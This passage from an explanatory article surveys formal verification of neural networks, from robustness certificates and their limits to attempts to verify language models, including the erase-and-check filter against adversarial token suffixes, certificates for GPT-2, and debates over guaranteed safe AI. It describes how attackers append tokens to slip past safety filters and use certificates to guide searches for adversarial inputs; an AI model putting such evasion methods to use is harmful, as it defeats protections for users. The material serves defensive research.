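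Marabou's proofs work only with Marabou. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2026), Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer propose a common format that different branch-and-bound verifiers can produce, based on the tree of on/off cases. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

Proof checking guards against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but the proof still applies only to the network in exact arithmetic. The Imandra checker could therefore correctly accept a proof for one of Szász and colleagues' backdoored networks.

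### Certificates for secret weights

All these checks require access to the network's weights, which companies often keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could use one to show a customer that its network is robust at a given input while keeping the weights private.

Rounding is an even bigger problem for zero-knowledge proofs, because they work with whole numbers in a finite range and lose more precision when imitating fractions than floating-point arithmetic does. Das, Ng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Azkaban* that earlier systems for certifying networks ignored this loss of precision and could therefore certify something false. Their system uses interval arithmetic with sound rounding at every step. It produces proofs of individual fairness, a property similar to robustness,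 up to about 100 times faster than the best earlier system. As far as they know, it is also the first to produce zero-knowledge proofs of robustness.

Interval bounds are so loose that a company that wants such certificates would probably have to train its network to suit those bounds. Its customers would also need evidence that the network answering their requests is the one the proof covers.

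## What does a robustness certificate leave out?

A correct certificate guarantees that a network gives the same answer at every point of one perturbation set around one input. It does not show whether that answer is right, or how the network behaves on other inputs or under other changes.

### From test images to new ones

Certified accuracy extends the guarantee to new inputs from the same source, but only as a statistical estimate. One of Kaulen's CIFAR-10 networks had a certified accuracy of 66.04% on 10,000 test images at radius 2/255. If those images are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for all images from that source is

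66.04% ± 1.96 · √(0.6604 × 0.3396 / 10,000) = 66.04% ± 0.93%

or about 65.1% to 67.0%. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, proved that certified accuracy over the whole source is a lower bound on accuracy under any attacker who stays within the radius. Their proof assumes that the true label never changes within the radius, which is sometimes false. The interval also assumes that the developer did not choose settings on the test images, as many researchers do.

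This figure is an average, so it does not show whether the network is robust at a particular new image. To find out, the developer has to run the verifier when the image arrives, which Mangal and colleagues call inference-time certification. The program returns the network's answer if it can certify the arriving image at radius ε, and otherwise abstains. If the attacker can move an image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered version. A certificate for the altered version therefore covers the original too, and both get the same answer. This requires a very fast verifier, and Mangal and colleagues recommend Lipschitz methods. (Two of them, Hu and Fredrikson, also developed the Lipschitz network LipNeXt.)

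If the source of the inputs changes, the confidence interval no longer applies. For example, suppose every test input for the two-unit network with the constant 2.5 belongs to class A and has both coordinates between −0.2 and 0.2. The network is robust at radius 1 at all of them, so its certified accuracy is 100%. If a new sensor then adds 2 to every x₁, the inputs move close to (2, 0), where the margin is about −1.5. The network gets every new input wrong, although all the old certificates are still true.

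The developer then needs labelled inputs from the new source to measure certified accuracy again. A verifier can't cover every realistic input instead because, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, the inputs a network will receive in use usually have no precise mathematical definition. Specifications approximate these inputs with small regions around known examples.

### Attackers who ignore the norm

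Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers on defences gave the attacker the same task: take a random input and change it by at most ε in some norm. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no convincing example. Real attackers work under other limits:

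- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen.
- A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.
- A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working.
- Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

An attacker may be able to submit unaltered inputs until the network gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Robust training often makes this easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered inputs. De Palma's certified CIFAR-10 network for radius 8/255 misclassified 45% of unaltered images, so this attack would take about two tries on average.

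One of the paper's own authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagreed with part of this argument. In a separate subsection, he argued that for security it also matters whether errors are easy to find and to repeat, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. De Palma's results allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a share q of inputs comes from attackers, and that on those inputs only proved answers count. The network's score is then

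(1 − q) · ordinary accuracy + q · certified accuracy

The certified network beats the adversarially trained one when q is above about 10% at radius 2/255, and above about 39% at radius 8/255. If we measure robustness by accuracy under AutoAttack instead of certified accuracy, the adversarially trained network does better at every q. The choice therefore depends on both how common attackers are and how much the developer values proof.

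Defenders of the small-norm approach accept that the attacker it assumes is unrealistic, but Carlini and colleagues argue in their 2019 advice on evaluating defences that a network that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. This makes sense for images, because an attacker who can crop or repaint a picture can usually also change each pixel slightly. The set of small changes then lies inside the set of realistic ones, so any failure on the small set is also a realistic failure, but a proof of robustness on the small set doesn't cover the other realistic changes.

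The reply is weaker when the attacker cannot set the input values directly. For example, a malware detector may receive a list of features computed from a program, and a small change to that list may not correspond to any working program, so the detector could fail a small-norm test and still resist every real attack.

Mangal and colleagues add that the obvious alternative, a set of all images that look the same to a person, has no formal definition that a verifier could use. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

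### Does robustness to one change carry over to others?

A certificate in one norm guarantees little in another. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes only up to 8/255, or about 0.03, because changing a single colour value by 9/255 falls outside the guarantee. By comparison, published ℓ2 certificates for CIFAR-10 often have radii of 0.25 or 0.5.

Networks can resist changes that their certificates don't cover, but experiments have found large gaps in this robustness. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained for an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Their attack kept the digit and the pixels next to it unchanged and altered the rest of the background freely. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, usually within about six tries, and required no knowledge of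 its weights.

Robustness may not even extend to a slightly larger radius in the same norm. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues note that MNIST networks trained to be robust at radius 0.3 have very little robustness at 0.4. However, Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which training against norm-bounded attacks also helped against other changes, though a developer who hopes for this benefit has to test for it.

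### Specifications for other kinds of change

Verification methods carry over better than robustness does. Suppose that g(x, θ) is the image x after a change controlled by a few parameters θ. The perturbation set is then

S(x) = { g(x, θ) : θ in a stated range }

and the verifier can treat g and the classifier as one larger network whose input is θ. For a rotation, θ is one angle. For camera motion, it has up to six numbers, three for position and three for direction.

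In the two-unit network with the constant 2.5, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius at the input (1, 0) is 0.25. Rotating this input around the origin by 15 degrees changes x₂ by 0.26, which exceeds that radius. But rotating it by any angle t gives the point (cos t, sin t), where the margin is at least 0.5. The network is therefore robust to every rotation of this input, although no ℓ∞ certificate could show it.

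With so few parameters, a verifier can split their ranges into small pieces. But it also has to bound g, which for a rotated image includes sines, cosines and the blending of neighbouring pixels. Camera motion is harder still, because a moving camera can reveal parts of a scene that the original image doesn't show.

No simple formula describes fog or a worn road sign. A developer can instead train a generator, a network that produces altered images, and use it as g. The proof then applies to a learned distribution shift. It covers only the images the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images represent real fog or wear.

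Another kind of specification lets the attacker change a limited number of pixels to any value. An ℓ∞ certificate at 0.3 does not cover even one pixel turned from black to white. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels, too many for a verifier to check one by one. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses branch and bound on the positions of the changed pixels. The program computes a linear bound on the margin and subtracts the five largest reductions that individual pixels could cause. If the result is not positive, it splits the problem according to where the changed pixels may lie.

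To limit the number of cases, the program groups the pixels so that each group covers several combinations. For example, the groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} together contain all six pairs of pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. For changes of up to five pixels, Deng and colleagues verified 87.2% of candidate problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The best earlier tool verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

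Some specifications relate several inputs or networks to each other. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should never lead to very different actions. Another specification covers universal perturbations, where the attacker must apply the same change to many images. A network can be safe from this attacker even if every image has its own adversarial example. Cordeiro and colleagues describe equivalence, which requires two networks to give similar outputs for the same input.

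VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating properties at VNN-COMP, originally allowed a property to refer to only one network. Version 2.0, which Ladner and colleagues used in 2026, allows several, so developers can at least state such properties in a common format.

### When the right answer changes

Robustness is desirable only if the correct label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Tramèr and colleagues studied cases where it changes. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the attacker alters the image enough that people give it a different label, but the network's prediction stays the same.

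They made such examples from MNIST digits in two ways. A program looked for the most similar training image of another digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of images and the hand edits on 88%.

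They tried these images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. On the program's 100 images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched 12% of the time. These results don't contradict the proof, which guarantees that the label will stay the same even when the edit means it should change.

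The problem also affects the standard MNIST radius of 0.3, where hand edits changed the digit that people saw in 26% of images. Recent networks certify about 94% of test images at this radius. If the 26% is representative, at least 20% of test images have a certificate that forces the network to give a wrong answer somewhere in the perturbation set. (With only about 50 edited images, the 26% is uncertain by about 12 points either way.)

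On colour photographs, the usual radii are probably too small for this to happen often. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual maximum of 8/255, reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. The problem could matter more if researchers learn to certify larger radii.

A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is unattainable because building it would be as hard as solving the classification problem. A perfect measure would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so a program could classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

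### The limit set by overlapping classes

Even without these label changes, the highest possible certified accuracy can be below 100%. Suppose that an input is one number, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the correct label is A below 0.5 and B above it. A classifier that is always right has its boundary at 0.5. At radius 0.1, it is not robust at any input between 0.4 and 0.6, because a change of less than 0.1 can move the input across the boundary. Moving the boundary adds errors elsewhere, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 80%.

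*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) generalises this argument. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, and it is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. For example, a photograph of a dog's back may look just like a cat. Requiring robustness spreads each input's label over its neighbourhood, so the classes overlap more. On one artificial dataset, this raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%.

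Zhang and Sun estimate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The best result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%. Kaulen's network has since reached 66.04%, within 1.5 points of the estimated limit.

Results from randomized smoothing suggest that the ceiling is too low, since a true ceiling would apply to smoothed classifiers too. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached certified accuracies at ℓ2 radii of 0.25 and 0.5 that, by linear interpolation, give an estimate of about 69% at 0.43, the radius that covers every ℓ∞ change of 2/255.

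The estimate could easily be wrong, because nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and Sun approximated it by kernel density estimation, which spreads some probability around each known image and can make classes overlap more than they really do. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict if different classes are at least 2ε apart, and they cite evidence that standard datasets meet this condition. Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. Overlap certainly limits certified accuracy, but the amount of overlap in CIFAR-10 remains unknown.

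A weaker requirement, probabilistic robustness, allows the network to fail on a small share of the perturbation set. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), overlapping classes also limit the accuracy achievable under this requirement, but the limit corresponds to the one for ordinary robustness over a much smaller neighbourhood.

### Do certificates make a system secure?

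Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may even harm it. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, which is the distance to the nearest adversarial example only if the current label is right. When a classifier is in use, nobody knows the right label, and an attacker may already have altered the input. A classifier that always gives the same label would receive a certificate for every input, including those it mislabels.

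An adversarial example can have a robustness certificate. In the two-unit network with the constant 1.5, the point (1, 1) is an adversarial example for the input (0, 0), and the network gives the same wrong answer everywhere within a radius of 0.25 around (1, 1).

However, a defender who expects changes of up to 1 would require a certificate at radius 1, as in inference-time certification, and would reject (1, 1). Mangal and colleagues prove that this defense works against any attacker who stays within the limit. If the attacker moves the input by 2, to (2, 2), the wrong answer has a certificate up to radius 1.25, and the defender accepts it. Cullen and colleagues agree that the label cannot change if the attacker stays within the certified radius, but the two groups disagree about whether a defender can know the attacker's limit.

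Rejecting uncertified inputs also means rejecting some unaltered ones. The unaltered input (0, 0) is robust only up to 0.75, so this defender would reject it too. An attacker can also make small changes to inputs just to get them rejected, which could put a system out of service.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to rule out places to search for adversarial examples, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This matters mainly when the network is secret, because an attacker who knows the network and the defence can compute the certificates anyway. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker has this knowledge.

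Their last concern is that organisations will hear the word "guarantee" and neglect other protections, turning certification into "security theater". They consider the reply that a partial defence is better than none, but think false confidence could outweigh the benefit. This is a claim about how people behave, and they give no example of an organisation that has made this mistake with certificates. Still, it is a reasonable warning to developers who report a certified radius without explaining why an attacker would stay within it. A known limit on sensor noise could justify a radius, but a spammer who can compose any image has no comparable limit.

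## Can language models and other advanced AI systems be verified in this way?

So far, language models and other advanced AI systems can be verified only in small part. Researchers have verified small text classifiers, filters that screen prompts, and some effects of tiny changes inside GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Current verifiers cannot handle a whole modern language model, and nobody has defined "harmful output" precisely enough for a verifier to check.

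### Why alignment researchers want worst-case guarantees

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In 2018, Paul Christiano, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that good average performance is not enough for a powerful system, because one rare failure could quickly do irreversible damage. He considered three ways of improving worst-case behaviour: adversarial training, verification, and transparency, which means looking inside a model to understand how it reaches its answers.

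Random testing reveals little about rare failures. To be 95% confident that a model fails on less than a share p of inputs, a developer needs about

3 / p

random tests without a single failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is 3 million tests, and a model with that failure rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a billion requests. The test inputs must also resemble those the model will receive in use. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a later post that builds on Christiano's ideas, is about a model that does well on its training inputs but behaves unacceptably on some input after deployment.

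Adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail, but the search may stop too early. Christiano gave the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. Finding the 25th failure would take more than a year, and a complicated world could still cause many more.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) applied adversarial training to a language task. A classifier filtered suggested story continuations and was meant to remove any in which someone was injured. People used a software tool to search for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers then trained the classifier on these examples. After this training, people using the tool could still find failures, but each one took them 26 minutes instead of 13.

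A proof of robustness would make it unnecessary to keep searching for failures. Christiano saw two obstacles, the complexity of the model and the lack of a specification. The lack of a specification looked harder to overcome at first sight. He was more hopeful about complexity, because developers can train a model to be easy to verify and can choose a property that it satisfies by a comfortable margin. Certified training does this for image classifiers.

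He also pointed out that a relaxation allows the attacker moves that no real attacker could make, so someone has to define what counts as failure for those moves too. This is easy for an image classifier, because the margin can be computed for any numbers. It is much less clear what would count as a harmful reply to an input halfway between two sentences.

In 2019, Pushmeet Kohli and colleagues at DeepMind described a similar research programme of testing whether a system meets its specification, training it to do so, and proving that it does. They too listed writing good specifications as an open problem.

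### Words, attention and size

Unlike an image, which can change by any small amount, a prompt changes by whole tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, which *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) identifies as a basic obstacle to verification. Even if an attacker can only keep each word of a 20-word sentence or replace it with one of four synonyms, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions of the sentence.

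Verifiers avoid listing the versions by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. They enclose the embeddings of a word and its synonyms in a continuous set, which also contains points that match no word. Suppose the input to the two-unit network with the constant 1.5 is a word with embedding (0, 0), and its synonyms have embeddings (0.7, 0) and (0, 1). The margins are 1.5, 0.1 and 0.5, so the network answers A for all three words. But the smallest box around them has a corner at (0.7, 1), where the margin is −0.2. A verifier that checks the box would report a counterexample that matches no word. The triangle between the three words works better here because the smallest margin on it is 0.1.

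Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers decide how much each token draws on the others. An attention layer computes a score s for each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k)

Fixing the on/off states of ReLUs does not make these products and exponentials linear. Normalisation layers are also difficult because they divide by a measure of the values' spread, which also depends on the input.

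Bounding each attention weight separately loses the information that the weights add up to 1, which a proof may need. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights that lie between 0.5 and 0.7, between 0.3 and 0.5, and between 0.2 and 0.4. From these limits alone, the second weight could equal the first, so a verifier cannot prove that the first token gets the most attention. A verifier that also uses the sum can prove it, because the only weights within these limits that add up to 1 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

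*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improves the bounds in another way. Earlier verifiers relaxed softmax independently of how the rest of the calculation uses its outputs. *Vertex-Softmax* finds the exact worst case of a weighted sum of the softmax outputs when each score has its own lower and upper limits. The worst case can always be found with every score at one of its two limits. With n tokens there are 2ⁿ such combinations, but after sorting, only a number proportional to n need checking.

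All these errors get worse in larger models because they build up from layer to layer. At VNN-COMP 2026, the best verifier often failed even on small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, while the smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million.

### Certificates for text classifiers

One way to make the problem manageable is to verify only the last step. In the safeNLP benchmark, a transformer turns a sentence into an embedding, and a small separate network classifies the embedding. The benchmark's instances involve only the small network. One task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and another concerns medical questions.

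*ANTONIO* (2023), which developed this approach, acknowledges that such a proof can provide little assurance. A verifier proves that the model gives the right label to every point in some region of the embedding space. If the region contains only sentences already tested, the proof gives no more assurance than measuring accuracy. A larger region can include new sentences, but some of them may have a different meaning and need a different label.

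*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021) introduced DeepT, a verifier that encloses the possible values at each layer in a zonotope, a shape made by adding limited multiples of fixed vectors to a centre. DeepT was the first verifier to certify transformers on long sequences in which an attacker may replace every word with a synonym. Checking each combination of synonyms separately would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) also uses zonotopes, to certify fairness and the detection of toxic text under synonym replacement.

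The certified accuracies can still be low. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) studied very small text models, including one based on Mamba, an architecture that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. After ordinary training, interval bounds certified none of the test documents against synonym replacement. Certified training raised certified accuracy to 47.6%, below the researchers' target of 60%, with an ordinary accuracy of 61.7%, below their target of 78%.

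They also asked whether the certificates would still hold if the context grew without limit. After further training for this purpose, three versions of the model kept 89%, 52% and 35% of their certificates.

Some useful properties can be specified without a list of synonyms. For example, *NLP Verification* (2024) describes a requirement that a classifier not become more confident as words are removed from its input. This requirement is easy to state formally, but it catches only one kind of mistake.

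### A filter with a guarantee

A developer can also put a verified filter in front of a language model that can't itself be verified. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces one called erase-and-check. It defends against attackers who add tokens to a harmful prompt to stop a safety filter from recognising it.

Suppose an attacker can add up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. Erase-and-check runs an ordinary safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check must also reject the altered prompt, whatever the attacker added.

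The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, and measuring it requires no attacks. It was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. A filter that rejects everything would also score 100%, so accuracy on safe prompts matters too. With d = 20, accuracy on safe prompts was 97% for Llama 2 and 98% for DistilBERT. DistilBERT's training data included shortened safe prompts, because each shortened version the filter checks is another chance for a false alarm.

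The amount of work depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 100-token input and up to 20 added tokens, the method has to check the following numbers of versions:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Separately, anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

So the certificate is practical for the first two cases but not the third. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts. One detected more than 90% of prompts altered by a known attack while checking 30% of the shortened prompts, but it does not provide the guarantee.

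The certificate does not cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it. It also depends on the filter recognising the original prompt, and a filter that recognises every harmful prompt in one collection may still miss new ones. Nor does it guarantee that an attacker cannot get a safe prompt rejected. Kumar and colleagues think such an attack makes little sense, since users do not want their own requests refused, but someone who can insert text into a document that another person gives to the model might have a reason to do it.

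### What researchers have certified about GPT-2

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported certificates that GPT-2's predicted next token stays the same when all the input embeddings change slightly. They know of no earlier end-to-end verification of a language model with 124 million parameters.

The certified radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. They also cover only the next token, while a reply may contain hundreds.

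The end-to-end results are also not full proofs. The method approximates the layers by a linear function and must allow for the approximation error. The proven limit on that error is loose, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the error from samples and double the estimate. They call their certificates sound, and attacks found no counterexample, but the doubled estimate can still be too low. Their results for GPT-2's first attention layer do not use the estimate and are fully proved.

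In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified GPT-2 one layer at a time to find out whether a sparse autoencoder can be trusted. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's values as a short list of features that people can label, such as "pathogen" or "workplace". For each layer, they computed a proven limit on how far the autoencoder's output can differ from the real values when an attacker changes the input. Training the autoencoder with a verifier's bound in the loss lowered this limit by about 90% at one layer.

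The single-layer proofs do not yet combine into a proof for the whole model. That would require every output one layer can produce to lie within the set of inputs verified for the next layer. At layer 6, the verified set was about five times too small. To address this, Ladner and Althoff suggest tighter verifiers, larger input sets and retraining parts of the model.

Some of the difficulty lies in GPT-2 itself. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its predicted next token 21% of the time. No verifier, however good, could certify those predictions. (A different next token is not always a mistake, though, since there is usually more than one reasonable way to continue a sentence.)

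Work on larger models has begun. In September 2026, Hai Duong and colleagues published ZonoGPT, a step towards an abstract domain (a way of representing sets of values as they pass through the layers) for large GPT models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* describes an attempt to replace a transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that moves between states and assigns probabilities to texts. A statistical test then checks whether the two behave alike. So far, the guarantees apply only to a restricted kind of transformer.

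### Proofs based on how a model works

A verifier normally uses the values of a network's weights but no information about the algorithm they carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that algorithm, and knowing it could make proofs shorter. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list.

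There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impossible as lists get longer. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model pays more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number that gets the most attention. The proof has to bound how often each step can go wrong, which it can do without considering every list.

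The result is a lower limit on accuracy over all possible inputs, not a certificate for the neighbourhood of one input. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker limits, but a more faithful understanding of the model gave stronger ones. The main problem was small, patternless errors in the weights. A short proof has to allow for the case where they all add up in the worst way, much as interval bounds do.

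Language models do tasks for which nobody has such a complete explanation, so the method is far from covering them. Verification can also help interpretability by testing explanations. Earlier research had put two of GPT-2's attention heads (units within an attention layer) in the same class because both attend from a repeated name to related tokens. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each head's main target stays the same under input changes of up to 0.0005. They certified this on all 60 test sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other. The two heads may do the same job on ordinary inputs, but an explanation of the second is much less reliable once the input changes.

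### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues made the broadest case for proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argued that high-stakes systems need quantitative safety guarantees, as some other kinds of engineering do, and that testing alone cannot provide them. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
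- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof. This makes the aim more realistic, since few things in the physical world are certain.

Andrew Dickson replied to proposals of this kind in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main objection is that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. An accurate model of the harms people worry about most, such as an engineered disease, would need to describe biology and human behaviour in far more detail than anyone can now. It would also need measurements of the starting conditions that may be impossible to get.

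A short calculation shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to p if the model is accurate, and the model has a probability q of being wrong in some way that matters. Then

probability of harm ≤ p + q

If p is one in a million and q is 1%, the limit is about 1%. Improving the world model would lower this limit far more than improving the proof would. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a guarantee is relative to its world model, so the dispute is mostly about how small q can be. q can be small for a program whose inputs and outputs are all digital, or for a machine with well-understood physics. For a general assistant that advises millions of people, Dickson's objection seems right for now.

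Dickson also doubted that progress in AI would soon remove these obstacles. AI has since made proofs easier to produce. Ladner and Althoff, for example, used generative AI to write their proofs in Lean. Lean then checked the proofs, but it cannot check whether a world model is true.

A less ambitious guarantee covers only what the language model writes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes proven limits on the probability of rare unsafe outputs. This requires a way to decide which outputs are unsafe, but not a model of the outside world. The limit also depends on where the prompts come from. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a billion, ordinary users may never see that answer, but an attacker who finds the prompt can use it repeatedly.

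### Does the NIST theorem rule out such guarantees?

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, who says it shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If the proof applied to every kind of defence, certificates for language models might seem hopeless.

The theorem itself is narrower. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a valid proof. The theorem says that for every checker there is a true statement about the prompts a policy blocks that the checker can never accept. The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem due to Gregory Chaitin:

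1. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because adding harmless text to one gives another. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could accept a proof of the statement for some x. Then a program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found that proof, and output x.
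4. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program only has to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits. For large n the program is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs x, which contradicts the statement.

The first version of the theorem assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of unlimited length. A second version covers prompts that fit in a real model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. Both assume that a program can go through the blocked prompts one by one.

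The theorem does not support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. The statement that checkers cannot prove is about the length of the shortest program that outputs x, not about whether x is harmful or whether a guardrail blocks it. A filter can reject a prompt without using any information about such programs. For example, a filter that rejects everything lets no prompt through. That filter would be useless, but the theorem applies to it too, so the theorem cannot imply that every filter lets something through.

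The theorem does not affect bounded certificates either. Given enough time, a complete verifier can always determine whether a ReLU network keeps its answer on a bounded set. Erase-and-check also keeps its guarantee, because that guarantee is limited to a stated number of tokens added to prompts that the filter already recognises.

It may still be true that no useful language model can resist every harmful prompt, and Vassilev gives better reasons than the theorem elsewhere in the paper. People can express the same intention in endless ways, rules based on wording or apparent intent handle ambiguity badly, and attackers in a large public competition succeeded against almost all the AI agents they tried. NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice doesn't depend on the theorem and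 is sensible for any system whose inputs nobody can bound.
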